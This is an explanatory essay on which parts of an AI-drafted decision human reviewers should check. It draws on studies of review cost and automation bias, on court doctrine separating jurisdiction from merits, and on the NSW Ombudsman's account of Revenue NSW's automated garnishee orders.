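# Which parts of a decision humans should check when AI drafts most of it

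## The parts of a decision and the problem of checking all of it

Human oversight of automated decisions means having a person check what a computer has prepared before it takes effect. The computer may have filled in a form or drafted a letter or a judgment. The system may also be an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision and requests approval for what it is about to do. Many rules require human oversight without specifying what the person should check. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for instance, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify the level at which it must operate, as Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. A person can re-read the whole product, or check certain questions within it and leave the rest to the machine. Knowing what a decision consists of helps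 in choosing between these approaches.

### One decision, taken apart

Suppose someone has not paid a parking fine, and a government debt office wants to take the money from that person's bank account. Software has prepared the order and an officer has to approve it. Somebody, or some program, has to answer at least these questions along the way:

- Who may order a withdrawal, and is this officer one of those people?
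- Does the power extend to this kind of debt and this kind of account?
- Has everything happened that the law requires to happen first? The office may have to serve a notice, say, and then wait for a deadline to pass.
- What are the facts? How much does the person owe, and what do they live on?
- Should the office use its power here, and for the full amount?
- Do the written reasons support the outcome?

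Each of these is a sub-question, one of the separate questions that someone must answer to reach the decision. Who may order the withdrawal is a question of authority, which is the permission, from a law or a principal, that lets this decider take this kind of decision or action. A principal is whoever the decider acts for, which for an AI agent is usually the user. Whether the power extends to parking debts and joint accounts is a question of scope, the set of matters, objects or actions that the authority covers. The notice and the deadline are preconditions, which are facts or states of mind that must exist before anyone may use the power. Lawyers call a precondition a jurisdictional fact. The definition includes states of mind because a law can make a power depend on the officer being satisfied of something, which is harder to check than the date on a notice. Questions of authority, scope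 and preconditions are jurisdictional questions because they concern whether the decider may decide or act at all.

The remaining part is the merits, or whether the decision is right, given that the decider was entitled to make it. The merits include discretion, the decider's freedom to choose between lawful outcomes. The officer might lawfully take the whole sum today, take half of it, or wait until payday. A fact can be a precondition, like the date of the notice, or bear only on the merits, like the debtor's rent. The rent would also bear on the preconditions if the law forbade withdrawals that leave people unable to pay it.

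In ordinary practice, the officer sees a finished order and a button, without any such list. This is whole-output review, in which a person reads and approves the complete draft or action without being directed to particular sub-questions. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to oversight of AI in US public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) include it as one form of oversight, where a person decides whether to keep or change a complete AI output. They also note that there is little research on what oversight should look like in practice.

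### What it costs to check everything

For a lot of work, checking everything seems to take considerably less time than doing the work, though for some it takes nearly as long, as people often complain. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, compared the two times across 220 tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt at it, or about 27% as long. The first figure comes from the experts' own reports. The second is the time graders took to judge which piece of work was better, and certifying that work is free of errors would presumably take longer.

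Even when review takes only 27% as long as doing the task, it removes most of the gain in speed. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times faster than the experts, but once Patwardhan and colleagues counted the time to review them and redo the failures, an expert with GPT-5 was only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster than an expert alone. Newer models fail less, but review time still limits the gain. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that even with a perfect model that answers instantly, an expert who reviews every output at the same pace is at most 404/109, or about 3.7, times faster.

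The effort that review takes also depends heavily on the kind of work. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran four families of models on six document tasks typical of regulated finance and scored 5,093 pieces of output. Where a tool gave no indication of its confidence, reviewers had to check everything because they had no basis for skipping anything. Where the tool cited its sources and stated a confidence for each answer, checking 49% was enough to keep the remaining errors within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations. Ahuja concludes that review is easily worthwhile when the task is to pull fixed fields out of a document, but not when the work is mostly judgement, because checking then takes nearly as much effort as deciding. One reason, according to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), is that verifying that a statistical analysis suits the data requires the same knowledge as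 choosing the analysis. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, reports that physicians may even spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies.

Some errors can't be found by reading the draft, however carefully. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation because it appears in the draft, but can find a missing controlling precedent only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to it. The complaint that checking takes too much work is therefore correct for omissions.

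How much should a sensible reviewer check? Lijo has a small model of this. Suppose a draft contains a defect with probability q. Finding a defect that is there takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and a defect that escapes costs someone c minutes later on. After V minutes of checking, the chance of having found it is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The reviewer should stop when one more minute of checking would save less than a minute of expected trouble, which happens at

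V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R).

Checking a draft is not worthwhile if the drafter's error rate is below the threshold q†. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. If the drafter errs 10% of the time, each draft is worth about 12 minutes of checking; if it errs 1% of the time, each is worth less than a minute. As long as checking is worthwhile, the share of drafts that go out with a defect stays at q† however good the drafter is, so a better AI reduces checking time but not that share. Making defects quicker to find (a smaller κ) does reduce it. This is a toy model that allows only one defect per draft and assumes the reviewer knows the true error rate, but it gives a clear argument for directing reviewers to questions they can settle quickly.

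These problems get worse as the number of items to review grows. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V here is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. When the time needed exceeds the time available, reviewers skip or skim items. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites evidence from patent offices. When a promotion cuts examiners' hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

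He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) roughly tripled, while the pool of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Yet developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. Perhaps reviewers had been reading a lot of code that didn't need review, or perhaps the AI reviewers that the company brought in caught the problems. He, Agarwal and colleagues warn that reversals are a coarse measure and miss slower damage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in open-source AI projects, the human review rate for people who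 run fleets of agents fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The overall gap in review rates between AI-written and other changes disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very prolific operators account for it.

### Why reviewers accept what they see

More time would solve only part of the problem, because people tend to accept what a machine produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them.

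In the experiment closest to ordinary office work, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with planted errors. According to the summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty messages on average. The sample is small, but the task is one that doctors do in their normal work.

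An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The set-up was harsh, so these numbers are not a forecast for a real clinic. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more readily to outputs that are harder to verify, which matters for choosing what to check.

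Lijo tested whether reviewers miss errors because they don't look or because they look and fail to notice. The reviewers were AI, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. Each could look up any of the nine figures in a draft, and 30% of the drafts were wrong. Reviewers who knew this rate let no wrong figure through. Reviewers who had been told the rate was 3% looked up about seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the drafts. Every review that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, so errors survived only when reviewers hadn't looked up such a line. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh raise the same concern about people. They studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, and they argue that an agent that usually works can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users grow complacent. They add that a pause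 button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it.

The evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. Where experts did their own kind of work, the effect was much weaker or absent. In a 2026 randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The doctors who had help also saw the patient, so they had evidence of their own. Reading the whole draft can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinics, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human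 review of machine-transcribed notes, though it too describes omissions as hard to spot. Whole-output review probably works best when the reviewer knows the case independently and cares about the result. An officer approving the 400th withdrawal order of the week, with only the order as evidence, is in a worse position.

### The proposal, and three reasons to doubt it

One response is to have people check the jurisdictional questions rather than everything. Software would handle most of the merits, and a person would confirm that the decider has authority, the case is within scope and the preconditions hold.

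This approach has several advantages. The questions are few, whereas the facts and reasons in a file can run to hundreds of pages. They often have yes-or-no answers that a person can check against a written source, such as a statute, a delegation or a postal record. They also matter unusually much, because the whole order is void if the office never served the notice, however sensible the amount, whereas an order normally stands even if the officer chose a harsher instalment than a colleague would have.

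The proposal also fits what the research suggests about checking. In terms of Lijo's model, it gives the reviewer a small κ. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when verifying an answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A list of preconditions also helps reviewers catch omissions of listed items, because a missing notice is marked "no" instead of going unmentioned. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) measured how much that can matter, again with AI judges and not people. The judges had to tell a clinical note with a missing fact from the complete version of the same note, where guessing scores 50%. The best judge that gave each note one overall score got 53–65%. Marking each fact on a list as present or absent raised the score to 79%. About two thirds of the gain came from limiting the answers to those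 two options, and the rest came from having the list. When notes were judged singly instead of in pairs, even the best method caught only a little over a third of those with an omission at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

It may not be possible to draw a clear line between jurisdiction and merits. Suppose the law allows a withdrawal only if the officer is satisfied that it will not cause hardship. That is formally a precondition, but to check it the officer has to look at income, rent and dependants, which are most of what a review of the merits would cover. If many powers have preconditions like this one, the list of things to check will not be short.

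The check may also become a formality. The evidence on automation bias gives no reason to think short questions are exempt, and people can easily stop reading a question whose answer has been "yes" 999 times. Lijo's reviewer would stop deliberately once errors became rare enough. Another problem arises when an agent acts in many steps. Huang imagines a record of forty-seven approvals, each reasonable on its own, from which no one could tell where the steps lead. The user has approved each step without ever authorising the overall result.

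Finally, the worst errors may lie in the merits of a decision. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment were authorized to read the scans, so a jurisdictional check would have passed all of their wrong ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts grade GPT-5's failures, and the experts rated about 3% catastrophic. Examples of catastrophic failures include a wrong diagnosis and a recommendation to commit fraud, and checking who may decide would catch neither. The withdrawal order could also take money that someone needed for rent, even if the right officer issued it after a valid notice and an expired deadline.

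## Courts reviewing agencies: can jurisdiction be separated from the merits?

Lawyers have argued for about a century over whether jurisdiction can be clearly separated from the merits. The distinction mattered in practice because a judge reviewing a government agency's decision has to choose which parts to redo, when other people prepared the decision and often left a thick file behind it. Courts usually examine some questions closely and the rest lightly. For a long time, they sorted the questions partly by asking whether each one concerned the agency's jurisdiction.

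### What the judge has to read

When judges look hard at an agency's answer, they review it fresh (*de novo*), answering the question as if the agency had never answered it. When they look lightly, they defer to the agency, asking only whether a reasonable agency could have given that answer. If so, they let it stand even if they would have answered differently. Traditionally, judges review questions of law fresh, including whether the agency had authority, and defer on findings of fact and discretionary choices.

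What a judge needs to read differs greatly between questions of law, fact and discretion. A judge deciding afresh what a statute means reads the statute, the arguments and earlier cases, and may hardly need the evidence. A judge deferring on a fact reads the agency's record to check that it contains enough support for the finding. Under the classic British test, quoted in Oxford University Press' *Errors of law and control of fact-finding*, a court leaves a finding alone unless the officials "acted without any evidence" or took a view of the facts that nobody could reasonably hold. A judge deferring on discretion mostly reads the agency's reasons.

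Fresh review takes the most work when the question is one of fact, because no text settles it and the court may have to hear the witnesses again. Jurisdictional facts call for fresh review because the agency's power depends on them.

### Crowell v. Benson: one fact, tried twice

On 4 July 1927 Joe Knudsen was splicing a steel cable on a barge in Alabama when a piece of equipment fell and badly injured his leg. The barge's owner, Charles Benson, had recently fired him for cutting that cable, and Knudsen had come back to make amends. A federal law gave maritime workers a fixed sum for injuries at work, so his claim depended on whether he still worked for Benson. Letus Crowell, a deputy commissioner at the agency that handled these claims, heard most of the testimony and decided that Knudsen was still an employee. A federal judge then reheard the case from the beginning and disagreed. The Federal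 Judicial Center's *Crowell v. Benson* (2020) tells the story and reprints parts of the opinions and of the reaction to them.

In 1932 the US Supreme Court upheld the judge. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes accepted that an agency's findings on most facts, such as how an injury happened and how bad it was, should be final if evidence supported them. He made exceptions for whether the injury happened on navigable waters and whether the injured person worked for the person who had to pay. Congress had the constitutional power to impose this liability only where both were true, so Hughes called these facts jurisdictional and said a court must find them for itself, on its own evidence. His opinion, in the U.S. Reports, gives other examples of facts that courts had decided for themselves, such as whether a man the army wanted to hold under military law had enlisted, and whether a person facing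 deportation was a citizen.

Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting with two colleagues, saw no difference between employment and the other facts in a claim. He also objected that the Court let the judge consider evidence beyond what Crowell had collected. The legal scholar John Dickinson worried that a party with money could hold back its best evidence until the court hearing and get the agency's decision overturned there. Agencies were handling some 30,000 claims a year under this law alone. Hughes had answered that few people challenged awards on either ground.

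The flood that Dickinson feared never came because courts stopped doing the check, so its absence doesn't vindicate Hughes. Reuel Schiller, a legal historian whose account the Federal Judicial Center excerpts, found that the federal courts behaved as if *Crowell* did not exist. The Supreme Court itself narrowed the definition of a jurisdictional fact under this law until nothing remained of it.

It is also unclear whether the second hearing corrected an error. The two deciders heard different evidence about a loose working arrangement and disagreed, and nothing shows that the second was right. Louis Jaffe, another critic, complained that judges took a court's finding for "reality itself" and an agency's for a pale reflection of it. Benson's lawyers did have one good argument for new evidence. They said Crowell had relied partly on private inquiries he never disclosed, so a judge who read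 only his record could not have tested his conclusion. Any reviewer who sees only what the drafter chose to put in the file has the same problem.

### Anisminic: a tribunal misreads its rules

The British company Anisminic owned a mining business in Egypt worth over £4 million. Egypt seized it during the Suez conflict of 1956 and sold it to an Egyptian organisation, TEDO. Anisminic then made its own agreement to sell TEDO the business for £500,000. Egypt later paid Britain £27.5 million to settle such claims, and the Foreign Compensation Commission decided who qualified for a share. Its rules required that the original owner "and any person who became successor in title" be British. The Commission held that TEDO was Anisminic's successor, and since TEDO was not British, it rejected the main claim. An Act of Parliament barred courts from questioning the Commission's determinations.

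In *Anisminic Ltd v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1968), the House of Lords set the decision aside anyway. Lord Reid reasoned that if a statute lets only a qualified person make an order and forbids courts to question it, a court can surely still investigate a claim that the order was forged or its maker was unqualified, because the statute protects only real orders. He went further and said that even a body entitled to start an inquiry can make a void decision if it acts in bad faith or unfairly, answers a question that nobody referred to it, ignores something it had to consider, or relies on something it had no right to consider. He added that this list was not complete. On his reading of the rules, an original owner who applied in person did not have to prove anything about successors, so the Commission had asked a question it had no power to ask.

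Lord Morris dissented, though he agreed that in the easy case, where nobody had appointed the commissioners, a court could always hear evidence of that. But he thought that working out what the rules meant was exactly the job Parliament had given them. The case digest *There are no degrees of nullity* quotes him as saying that the Commission was never "more centrally within their jurisdiction" than when it did so.

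Reid and Morris were describing the same mistake, which Reid called exceeding a power and Morris called making an error while using it. Almost any misreading of an agency's rules fits either description, because every agency has to read its own rules before it can act. English courts later came to treat nearly all errors of law as grounds for setting a decision aside. Reid, however, wrote that if the Commission had been entitled to ask whether TEDO was the successor, its answer would have stood whether right or wrong.

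Paul Daly, a scholar of administrative law, argues in Administrative Law Matters' *Teaching Anisminic in a Foreign Language* that the case's list of fatal errors matters more than any "metaphysical" distinction between jurisdictional and other errors. That should appeal to anyone drafting a checklist, because it replaces a theory with a set of things to look for. But most of the errors on Reid's list take time to check. To find out whether the Commission relied on something irrelevant, for example, a reviewer has to follow its reasoning from start to finish.

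Reid had also hinted that Parliament would need a more specific clause to exclude judicial review. Parliament later wrote one for the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance, and it also covered decisions "as to whether they have jurisdiction". In 2019 a narrow majority of the UK Supreme Court held that judges could still review that tribunal's errors of law. English judges have been very reluctant to let any public body make the final decision about the limits of its own power.

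### City of Arlington: a mirage, or a question of who decides

American courts took almost the opposite route for forty years. Under *Chevron* (1984), when a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted any permissible reading by the agency that administered it. In *City of Arlington v. Federal Communications Commission* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether this rule also applied to an agency's reading of the limits of its own power. A federal statute required local governments to decide on applications for mobile phone towers "within a reasonable period of time". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had declared that this normally meant 90 days for a new antenna on an existing tower and 150 days for everything else. Two Texas cities argued that the FCC had no authority to interpret the phrase.

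Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, held that *Chevron* applied because, for agencies, the line between jurisdictional and other interpretations is "a mirage". He said the line is real for courts because Congress can tell a court which cases to hear but not how to decide them, so a wrong judgment from a court with jurisdiction is still binding. Congress prescribes both for an agency, so an agency that misapplies its statute exceeds its power just as much as one that acts outside its field.

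Scalia invented two statutes to illustrate this. One gives an agency "jurisdiction" to stop common carriers (companies that must serve the public) from imposing unreasonable conditions on access to their facilities. The other bans such conditions and lets the agency make rules to carry out the ban. Suppose the agency caps the price of internet access at $25 a month. Both statutes raise the same questions, whether the agency may regulate internet providers and whether it may set prices, but these look jurisdictional only under the first. Scalia thought any application of a broad term could be made to look jurisdictional, because deciding who counts as an "outside salesman", or where the "waters of the United States" end, also decides how far an agency's power reaches.

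Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with two other justices, said this missed the cities' argument. He wanted judges to decide, before deferring, whether Congress had given this agency the power to resolve this particular ambiguity, which did not require sorting big questions from humdrum ones. Otherwise the agency would "decide when it is in charge". Roberts pointed to statutes that divide power among several agencies, such as the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation, under which at least eight can make rules. For such statutes, asking only whether an agency administers the statute is not enough. He added that the distinction had not confused anyone in this case, since both the FCC and the lower court had discussed authority and the deadlines separately.

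Roberts has the stronger argument, at least on whether the questions can be separated. Scalia checked that Congress had given the FCC general power to make rules under the Act before he deferred. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed that the line was normally a mirage, also wrote that judges must decide independently whether Congress had delegated the power to interpret. Scalia and Roberts' real disagreement was over whether to check once for the whole statute or again for each disputed provision. Scalia objected to checking each provision on practical grounds. He warned that clever lawyers would "play the 'jurisdictional' card in every case" and that thirteen courts of appeals would give unpredictable answers.

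### Canada drops the category and the United States drops the deference

Canada's Supreme Court tried to reserve fresh review for a small class of "true" questions of jurisdiction, but later gave up. According to Administrative Law Matters' *The hopeless search for ‘true’ questions of jurisdiction*, written before then, the Court kept saying that such questions existed but had yet to identify one.

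The Supreme Court of Canada stopped treating jurisdictional questions as a separate class in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies living under false names. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate on the ground that the law excludes children of a foreign government's representatives or employees. The Court held that judges should normally review every aspect of a decision for reasonableness, but should decide questions of law afresh where a statute provides an appeal. Law Times' *Rule of law requires correctness standard for constitutional questions* lists the other questions that judges still decide afresh: constitutional questions, legal questions of central importance to the whole system, and questions about the boundaries between administrative bodies.

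These exceptions cover questions on which the legal system can't tolerate two answers. If two tribunals both claim a dispute, for example, a court has to choose between them. For everything else, Canadian judges examine both the reasoning and the result, which is closer to reading a whole draft than to working through a list. Vavilov won even under this more deferential review, because the Court found that the Registrar could not reasonably apply the exclusion to children whose parents had no diplomatic privileges and immunities.

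Some Canadian lawyers doubt that the category of jurisdictional questions has disappeared. Double Aspect's *Jurisdiction and the Post-Vavilov Supreme Court* (2021) points out that some questions are still preliminary, such as whether someone has met a condition for using another power in the same statute. On this view, *Vavilov* changed only how closely judges review them. Double Aspect's *The Continued Relevance of “Jurisdiction”* (2020) notes that the Court accepted that some limits on authority allow only one reading. A judge who asks whether the agency's reading of such a limit was reasonable will reach the same result as one who decides the question afresh.

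In the United States, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), with Roberts now writing for the majority. Judges must use their own judgement on every question of law, although they may learn from the agency's view, and they still defer on facts and policy. Scalia may still be right that jurisdictional interpretations are not a special class, but judges now look hard at all interpretations instead of deferring on all of them, as he concluded they should.

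The problem of separating jurisdiction from the merits has also returned under *Loper Bright*. Congress may still leave a choice to an agency, for instance by using a word like "reasonable" or "appropriate". The judge then has to set the limits of that choice and check that the agency stayed within them. A judge reviewing the tower deadlines today would still have to ask whether Congress left the FCC to define "a reasonable period of time".

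### Australia keeps jurisdictional error

Australia's High Court still organises its review of government decisions around jurisdictional error, partly because the constitution guarantees the Court's power to keep federal officers within the law. In principle, the judges enforce the limits of an official's power and leave the merits to the official.

Australian courts accept the problem for which *Crowell* is notorious, that deciding jurisdiction can mean deciding much of the merits. In *Enfield v Development Assessment Commission* (2000), a planning authority could approve a waste plant by itself only if the plant was not a "special industry", meaning roughly one likely to produce fumes or smells that would harm or offend the neighbours. The High Court held that judges had to decide this for themselves, though they could give weight to the authority's opinion. Much of what a planner would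 want to know about the plant was therefore a question of jurisdiction.

The Australian cases don't supply a list either. In *Kirk v Industrial Court* (2010), the High Court said it was neither necessary nor possible to define all the limits of jurisdictional error. In *Hossain v Minister for Immigration* (2018), it held that breaching a condition of a power is normally a jurisdictional error only if the breach could have changed the outcome. A tribunal had misapplied one visa criterion, but the applicant failed another because he owed the government money, so the error didn't invalidate the decision. A judge therefore sometimes has to work out how the rest of the decision would have gone before saying whether an error is jurisdictional. The Australian concept of jurisdictional error is useful as a name for errors serious enough to undo a decision, but less useful as advice on what to read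 first.

*Reason and Authority in Administrative Law* offers a philosophical defence of the line between jurisdiction and the merits. It treats jurisdiction as the scope of an agency's legitimate authority and borrows its account of authority from the philosopher Joseph Raz. For Raz, roughly, someone has authority over you when you would do better by following their directions than by relying on your own judgement. On this view, when an agency acts within its jurisdiction, its decision replaces the court's view of the merits, and the court should not even ask whether the decision was reasonable. This answers Scalia because it bases the line on who judges better rather than on how a statute is worded. But applying it requires knowing who judges better on each kind of question, and statutes rarely settle that.

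### The towers and the horse

The line between jurisdiction and the merits is clearest in the tower case. To decide whether the FCC may interpret "a reasonable period of time", a judge needs only a few provisions of one statute, and doesn't need to know how long permits take in Texas. One provision gives the FCC general power to make rules. The cities relied on two others, and Breyer rejected both arguments in a paragraph, because one provision preserves local authority but expressly exempts the limits at issue, and the other only covers how to sue. Someone could conclude that the FCC had the power and still think 90 days absurd. The answer on power also holds for every tower application in the country. That question isn't necessarily quick to answer, though. Going by Roberts's page references, the court of appeals spent about seven pages on authority and six on the deadlines.

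A footnote to *Crowell* in the U.S. Reports describes a case in which jurisdiction could not be separated from the merits. Massachusetts commissioners responsible for contagious animal diseases examined a horse, concluded that it had glanders, and ordered it killed. Members of a town's board of health killed it, and the owner sued them. The trial judge found that the horse did not have glanders. The state's highest court held that the board members' defence depended on whether the horse really had the disease, and that the commissioners' opinion did not settle this.

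The order to kill the horse apparently came from the right commissioners, and according to the order, their remit covered horses with contagious diseases. The remaining jurisdictional precondition, that the horse had glanders, is also the entire case on the merits. A reviewer can check it only by repeating the veterinary examination, preferably before the horse is killed.

A legislature could avoid this by letting the commissioners act whenever they are *satisfied* that a horse has glanders. A reviewer would then need only a minute to confirm that they had formed that opinion, but would have upheld the decision to kill this horse. The legislature has to choose between a check that takes more work but protects the owner from a mistaken diagnosis and a quick one that mostly doesn't.

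### What this means for a short list

The narrowest questions of authority belong on a reviewer's list. In *Anisminic*, Reid and Morris would both have let a court ask whether anyone had appointed the decision-maker, though they agreed on almost nothing else. Reid would also have let it ask whether the order was forged. Canadian courts still decide afresh which of two bodies has authority over a case.

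For every other candidate question, it helps to write down what the reviewer would have to read. If that includes the evidence file, whoever sets up the check has to either provide time and independent evidence for the question or knowingly leave the question out.

The wording of each item matters too. Scalia quoted his own earlier opinion that almost any agency action can be described as either exceeding authority or misapplying it, "depending on how generally one wishes to describe the 'authority.'" Checkl不ist questions have the same problem, and a list can be short because its questions are too vague to reveal errors. The answer to "May this office collect debts?" will always be yes, whereas answering "May this office collect this sum from this person today?" requires checking nearly the whole decision.

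Reviewers should also settle what a rule means before they check individual cases. Whether an original owner must prove anything about successors affects every claim by an original owner, so one careful answer can correct them all, whereas whether Knudsen worked for Benson affects only one claim. Whoever answers the question about successors has to start from the law rather than the drafter's version of it. If the Commission had written its own checklist, it would have included whether the successor was British, and a conscientious reviewer would have confirmed that TEDO was not and approved the rejection.

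## Debt recovery in Australia: one officer confirming the preconditions of thousands of orders

Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and debts for the Australian state of New South Wales, wrote its own checklist. From March 2019, one of its officers approved withdrawals from the bank accounts of people with unpaid fines, often thousands of people at a time, by looking at a list of green lights. Some of the lights stood for legal preconditions, so this was close to a real trial of having people confirm jurisdiction while software does the rest. The fullest account is the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024), a report to the state parliament by the official who investigates complaints about public agencies.

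### From 6,905 orders to a million and a half

A garnishee order makes someone who owes money to a debtor pay it to the creditor instead. A bank legally owes its customers their balances, so an order to a bank takes money from the debtor's account, up to the amount of the debt. Only courts used to make these orders, after considering the debtor's circumstances. Since 1998 the state's debt agency has also been able to make them for unpaid fines, without telling the debtor beforehand. By that stage the debtor should have received at least three notices and lost their driving licence or vehicle registration, if they had one.

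Staff issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11. Around 2013 the agency began sending them to banks electronically, and in 2017–18 it issued 1,517,748. From January 2016 software selected the debtors and sent the orders to the four biggest banks, and no person decided on any of them. There were fewer debtors than orders because a debtor's bank is often unknown, so the software sends orders to one bank after another. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), an earlier case study of the system, reports that the 1.6 million orders issued in 2018–19 covered about 237,500 people.

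People often learned of an order when they couldn't pay for their groceries. Complaints to the Ombudsman rose from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15. Many of the people who complained accepted that they owed the fine but objected to having nothing left to live on. Revenue NSW at first offered them a $100 refund. In August 2016 it began telling banks to leave a minimum balance, then $447.70, and in September 2018 it added a machine-learning model that predicts which debtors are vulnerable and excludes them from orders. Complaints fell from 214 in 2015–16 to 40 in 2018–19, and refund requests fell from 1,963 to 557.

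The NSW Ombudsman thinks these changes probably explain the fall in complaints. Both changes concern the merits, and most of the fall came before any officer checked anything.

### Why the Fines Act needs a person

Two sections of the state's Fines Act 1996 govern these orders. Under section 71(1), enforcement "is to be taken" against someone who has not paid a fine as required by a notice served on them, if one of two conditions is also met. Either the state has no licence or registration to suspend, or the fine is still unpaid 21 days after the head of Revenue NSW told the transport agency to act. Enforcement can mean seizing property, registering a charge on land to secure the debt, or making a garnishee order.

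Under section 73, the head of Revenue NSW, or a public servant with delegated power, "may" make a garnishee order, but "only if satisfied" that section 71 authorises enforcement against the debtor.

Section 73 requires an officer to be satisfied that section 71 authorises enforcement. A computer could establish whether section 71 authorises it from a payment record and a date, but being satisfied is a state of mind, and all the lawyers who advised on the system agreed that a person has to form it. The Act therefore requires both that the 21 days have passed and that an officer has concluded that they have. If nobody had considered the matter, an order could be unlawful even against someone who owed the money and had ignored every notice. The "satisfied" clause therefore made full automation unlawful, although a similar clause would have made the order in the Massachusetts horse case easier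 to defend.

James Emmett, a senior barrister whom the NSW Ombudsman consulted in 2020 with Myles Pulsford, pointed out that parliament could fix this by making the precondition a plain fact rather than a state of mind. Their opinion, which the Ombudsman published in full, also raised the possibility that the missing state of mind made no legal difference. As in *Hossain*, an error may not count unless it could have changed the outcome, and section 71(1) seems to require some form of enforcement anyway.

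### How an officer approved a batch of 7,386

In December 2018 the Ombudsman suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice on whether it could automate these orders. Revenue NSW added a human step instead, in March 2019. The process then ran like this:

1. A database holds each debtor's fines, addresses, payments and contacts with the agency.
2. Every working day a rule engine, a program that applies fixed rules to those records, picks the next action for each debtor. It has more than 130 rules, and they favour garnishee orders to the four big banks because these are cheap and often succeed.
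3. Before the nightly file goes to the banks, the software produces a Check Summary Report. This is a single report on everyone selected that day, with a spreadsheet of the raw data attached.
4. Each line of the report has one criterion and a traffic light. Eleven criteria must hold for everyone on the list, such as being between 18 and 70 or owing at least $20. Another sixteen must hold for nobody, such as being dead, bankrupt, in prison or on a payment plan.
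5. If every light is green, the officer approves the whole batch. If one is red, staff remove the file that caused it, ask the analysts to look for a fault, and then approve the others.

The report for 23 March 2020 covered 7,386 debtors. An officer who spent ten minutes on it would have had about a twelfth of a second for each debtor. Reading each file for one minute would have taken about 123 hours, or more than three working weeks.

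That report did have a red light, because the list included a company and the automatic process was only for individuals. Staff removed the company and passed it to a team that could issue the order by hand. The check worked, but the company was otherwise suitable for a garnishee order, so the mistake was only about which team should handle it.

Red lights are rare because the rule engine has already removed everyone who fails the criteria before the report applies much the same criteria to whoever is left. A red light can appear only if someone has coded a rule wrongly or if the engine's rules and the report's criteria don't match. If a software update broke the bankruptcy rule and let bankrupt people through, the report would probably show it, so the report is a decent software test. But it isn't obvious why a person needs to check the report, since a program can stop a file when a light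 turns red.

The lights can't reveal most of the other errors that matter:

- **Wrong or missing records.** The light for service of the notice is green if there is no record that the post returned the notice to the sender. It would be equally green if a new tenant had thrown the letter away.
- **A misreading of the law.** If the programmers misunderstood section 71, the engine and the report would share the mistake.
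- **Information that no rule looks for,** such as a letter in which the debtor explains that a relative is dying.
- **What the banks do next.** Some people have complained that their bank took welfare payments that federal law protects, or took money from someone with the same name as the debtor.

The lights are also only as reliable as their thresholds. The NSW Ombudsman's *Appendices Revenue NSW* reproduces several versions of the report. In one, the vulnerability light is green if nobody on the list has a score above 35%, and in a later example the cut-off is 85%. Revenue NSW had expanded the model's inputs in 2022, so the scores may not be comparable. But an officer who glances at the colour won't notice the change, and someone with a score of 60% would be off the list under the 35% threshold and on it under the 85% threshold.

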